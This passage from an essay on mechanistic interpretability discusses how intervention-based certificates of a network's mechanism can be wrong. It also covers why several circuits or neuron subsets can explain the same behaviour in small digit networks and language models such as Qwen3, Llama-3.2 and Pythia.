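In the red and green version, the ignored unit encoded the pointer's shape, while the separate route used colour. The unit gave the correct size for 99 per cent of digits whose colour did not match, so a probe would have found that it encoded shape accurately, even though the unit had no effect on the output.

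When the researchers edited only the images, the certificates were correct because one of the candidates made the same predictions as the bypass network. Errors arose when they also allowed interventions on the unit itself. In one run, the algorithm tried to make the network select the left digit by flipping the pointer's unit instead of editing the pointer. The flip had no effect, but all the candidates predicted that it would switch the selection to the left digit, so the algorithm treated the unchanged output as evidence about that digit. It eventually certified that the network judged the left digit by either shape or colour, when the network used only colour.

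Such errors were common. In the continuous version, with a cost limit of 1, 97 per cent of the runs that allowed interventions on the unit ended with a false certificate. The algorithm tests only edits for which the candidates predict different results. Every candidate implied that the unit mattered, so the algorithm did not test that assumption, which was the only one that was wrong.

The remedy is to test some random edits after the algorithm stops, including edits on which the candidates agree. Twenty random checks exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates. Testing random edits from the start ruled out every candidate in 97 per cent of runs, correctly showing that the list was incomplete, but it required about three times as much testing as using the edits the algorithm selected.

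If the certificate is wrong about a share ρ of the allowed edits, a researcher needs about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks to find an error with probability 1 − β. When it is wrong about 5 per cent of edits, about 60 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, while 20 checks would find no error 36 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Passing the checks makes frequent errors less likely, but it does not prove that the true mechanism is on the list.

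This condition is the main obstacle to using such certificates on language models. In the digit networks, each digit had one known unit, and what each unit might do could be described briefly. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the relevant variables, and a flexible enough map between the network and those variables can make almost any algorithm appear to fit. They would also have to list the possible mechanisms, which requires much of the knowledge that the test is supposed to provide. Without a complete list, the certification algorithm can still rule out particular explanations, but the remaining ones could agree about an untested input and all be wrong.

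### Several explanations of the same network

The results of interventions may fit more than one explanation even when researchers can examine every component. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logic tasks and searched through all the candidate explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that fitted the same circuit. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the network. All of these met the usual standards for a good explanation.

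Sometimes researchers agree about the components but cannot tell how they connect. Suppose that component A copies the input, B copies A, and the output depends on only one of them, but researchers don't know which. Replacing both components with their values from another input changes the output in the same way in either case. So does changing A and letting B update, because B then takes the new value too. To tell the two cases apart, researchers must change B while leaving A alone, or change A while holding B fixed. A set of components can therefore pass every test that changes them together while the connections between them remain unknown.

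In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested whether different neurons could produce the same effect in ordinary language models. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris", while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

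Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Usually a few neurons were enough to change the model's preference, and in many cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it:

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the preference | Of these, questions with two separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

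Each of these subsets may be part of one widely spread signal rather than a rival mechanism. The effect grew fairly smoothly as Yavuz replaced more neurons, so the signal may need only a certain total strength to change the answer. This would also fit the finding that separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 on which it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the boundary between the two groups after seeing some of the results, so the difference needs confirmation.

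The same study shows why success on new inputs can be misleading. In a separate experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27 per cent. The effect carried over to reworded questions and to questions about other capitals, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. However, the model apparently relied on these neurons for a constant signal that had little to do with any particular capital, rather than for facts about each country. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and replacing their activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the answers.

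*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. The data may be too limited to choose between them, as with the coloured digits before anyone edits them, or the network may really contain several pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. In the second case, the remedy is to ask more detailed questions through targeted interventions.

Some differences between explanations are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an explanation depends on the chosen level of detail, so no network can have only one explanation. For example, a full account of a circuit and a short summary of the circuit's algorithm can both be right.

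### Whether agreement is enough

Choosing between the remaining explanations may be unnecessary if they make the same predictions about everything a user cares about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this view by treating an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a chosen set of questions about the effects of interventions. By this standard, the four candidates left after the fourth digit edit are equally good for someone who will only ever change one thing in that image.

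Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example from language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They automatically extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens from different frequency ranges. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which looked like evidence that the models handled the two kinds of token differently.

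Circuits found with tokens from one frequency range generally worked on the other ranges too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between ranges also gave no reliable evidence of different computations. Even repeated searches within the same range found different connections, so the search method seems to pick one of many circuits that work equally well.

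As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Direct interventions showed that the two rules depended on different components, and their method detected this difference. It could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or differences within individual components.

The circuits' accuracy also depended on which connections the test kept. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search did not select. This raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A researcher who used the looser test might conclude that two circuits were interchangeable when much of their accuracy came from the extra connections.

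Different circuits for the same behaviour may not be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they look for circuits and found that the resulting circuits did not work alike. Researchers therefore need to test whether circuits agree rather than assume that they all describe the same mechanism.

I think the reply succeeds when a user can say in advance which interventions matter. An engineer who wants to know how a digit classifier responds to small changes in colour can list those changes and test for agreement. The reply is much weaker for a developer who wants to know how a language model will behave in situations nobody has anticipated, because explanations that agree on every listed intervention may differ there.

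Which interventions are relevant also depends on how the user plans to use the explanation. For someone who only edits images, the ignored unit in the bypass networks makes no difference, and the certificates are correct. But someone who used that unit to monitor the red and green version would read the pointer's shape while the network acted on its colour.
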